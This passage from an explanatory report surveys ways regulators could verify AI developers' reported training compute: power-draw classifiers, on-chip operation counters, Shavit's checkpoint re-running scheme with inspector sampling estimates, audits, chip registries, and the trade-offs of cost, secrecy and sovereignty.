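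More recent experiments measure electric current directly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. The probe made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models, or did work unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

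Training is recognizable partly because each step ends with an update to the model's parameters. During the update, the chip spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, so its power use drops briefly. Inference has no such update. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that they tested only one chip and that the method requires physical access to the hardware.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson provided an early figure that November in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Kimpson's monitor learns what the operator's declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded periods of undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate would produce about 245 false alarms in 90 days, but one alarm is too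 few to estimate the rate reliably.

None of these classifiers counts operations. They help an inspector decide how much of a measured total to attribute to training.

### Counters on the chip

A counter on the chip could remove the guesswork about utilization by adding up operations as they happen. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and data transfers. But its counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and a regulator would need something more secure. Ansari describes two kinds of proposal, one that would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip and another that would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor instructions and data.

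Neither has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such technology, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when Ansari's survey appeared in April 2026, secure counters would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. For domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters in the meantime.

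Even an exact count would include safety tests and repeated calculations, which the EU's rules exclude from the legal total, so a regulator would still need the developer's records to subtract them.

### Re-running parts of a training run

The most informative check is to repeat some of the training and see whether it gives the result that the developer reported. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that works as follows:

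1. During training, the developer saves a transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals, known as checkpoints.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a hash of the parameters in the chip's memory.
3. An inspector examines a random sample of chips and asks the developer for the transcripts that account for the hashes.
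4. On computers that both sides trust, the inspector picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and confirms that the result closely matches the second checkpoint.

Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original. It still might not show whether the report is accurate, because training is partly random. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different but equally valid parameters. Rerunning a few steps from a known checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, gives nearly the same result each time.

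Once the inspector has confirmed the transcript, they can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors can verify practically all properties of a training run, including the model's design and data, by re-running parts of it.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction q of all chips took part in a run and saved evidence of it, the chance that a random sample of s chips contains none of them is

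(1 − q)^s

Shavit wants at least a 90% chance of finding one, so this expression must be 0.1 or less. Consider a month-long run of about 10^25 FLOP in a world with ten million chips, each performing 3 × 10^15 operations a second. The run would occupy about 1,300 chips, of which 95% would have saved a hash, so q is about 0.00012. Inspectors would have to sample about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each could check 1,000 chips a year, the world would need 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 in 2021. A run ten times as large would use ten times as many chips, so inspectors would need only about a tenth of the sample to find it.

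Ansari lists this method among those that need research and development. Repeating the calculation is fairly simple, but Shavit acknowledged that nobody had a provably reliable way to confirm that a transcript was the original. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips able to log their parameters are one to five years away.

### Audits and legal powers

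Auditors can examine several kinds of evidence together and ask why a developer counted its compute as it did. They could catch errors that no meter would reveal, such as a developer misreading the EU's rules and leaving out the compute it used to generate private synthetic data. The developer's bills and electricity use would be consistent with its account, but its reported total would be too low.

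*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to staff, training processes and records of how a company allocates its computing. It defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and considers the top two not yet feasible.

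The European Commission has the broadest powers today. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The power to demand documents matters most for checking a compute figure, because evaluating a model shows what it can do but not how much compute went into it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, and that the unit responsible has a staff of 36.

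Illinois's annual audits will begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Keeping inspectors on site would be stricter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests this for AI companies under a possible international agreement, and notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

### How many chips outsiders can locate

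Inspectors can apply most of these checks only to chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. That is about twice the number in Shavit's calculation, so if the chips ran at the same speed, inspections would need about twice as many people.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. But it has traced only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total, to specific facilities. Governments could probably locate many more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

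Sources for checking reported compute include building permits, company documents and satellite images. Cooling equipment makes large data centers stand out from above, but an image doesn't show which chips are inside or what they are computing. Electricity records have a similar limitation, because a steady load of several megawatts could come from an AI data center or from one of the 137 cryptocurrency mining sites that the US Energy Information Administration has identified.

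A central registry could record who owns each chip. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, partly because few factories make advanced chips. A registry would help inspectors decide where to look, but it could not confirm a developer's figure. If every chip performed 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilization, the world's stock would perform 7 × 10^26 operations in a day, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training.

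Nuclear inspections show the danger of checking only what countries declare. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early focus on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country.

### Cost, trade secrets and sovereignty

Some checks require far more resources than others. Checking cloud records takes little work because providers already collect them and only a few customers use enough computing to matter. On-site inspections take much more labor, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk cases and use less demanding checks first. Shavit's system would interrupt training while chips save their hashes. It would also require storage for checkpoints, which can take up terabytes each, and computing power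 for the repeated steps. Shavit doesn't estimate the total cost but notes that developers would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

Developers also want to protect their data, parameters and training methods. Billing records contain none of these, but re-running a training segment requires all three. Under Shavit's proposal, the developer would first give the inspector only hashes of the transcript, and later load the full transcript onto an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The inspector would learn whether the transcript passed without seeing its contents.

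Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. Scher proposes that an AI system review a company's code and report only whether it complies, although inspectors would have to trust that system. These arrangements reduce the conflict between privacy and verification but don't remove it, and Ansari concludes that it's impossible to have both perfect privacy and perfect verification.

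Sovereignty is mainly a problem for international agreements. Countries that import AI chips may object to built-in controls that give the United States, or another chip-producing country, power over their computing. They have the most reason to object if a foreign government could disable the chips remotely. Some researchers propose requiring a majority of governments to approve any remote shutdown. It would be simpler to omit the remote off switch, since a chip can count operations without one. The IAEA is a precedent, since it inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states and cannot shut them down.

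### Proof of use and proof of purpose

Even if all these checks worked perfectly, a regulator would know how many operations a developer's chips performed and which of them were part of training, but not whether those operations made the model any better.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats evidence of compute use as only a starting point. Inspectors must then establish whether the operator has described the work correctly and whether the work complies with the rules. Re-running part of the training helps with the first question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this a test of faithfulness, which checks that the declared work produces the claimed result. But training on worthless data also changes a model's parameters, and an inspector who repeated it would get the same result.

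Bitcoin has an almost ideal check on work, since any node can confirm almost instantly that a block's hash meets the target. The check doesn't stop miners from profiting by wasting computing power, because nodes can't count a block that a miner never publishes or determine why a machine is idle.

To enforce a compute threshold, a regulator mainly needs to know whether the developer has counted all the compute it should. It doesn't have to prove that the training was useful, because useless operations count too. Under the EU's rules, what should be counted sometimes depends on what happened to the results, such as whether an earlier model's parameters went into the final one. The regulator can usually check this in the training records.

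Purpose matters much more under Westover and Sheffield's proposal to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The same training run could be part of a safety study or the first step toward a new product. The chips would perform the same operations in both cases, and repeating the run would produce the same parameters. An inspector would need internal documents or testimony to find out what the company intended.
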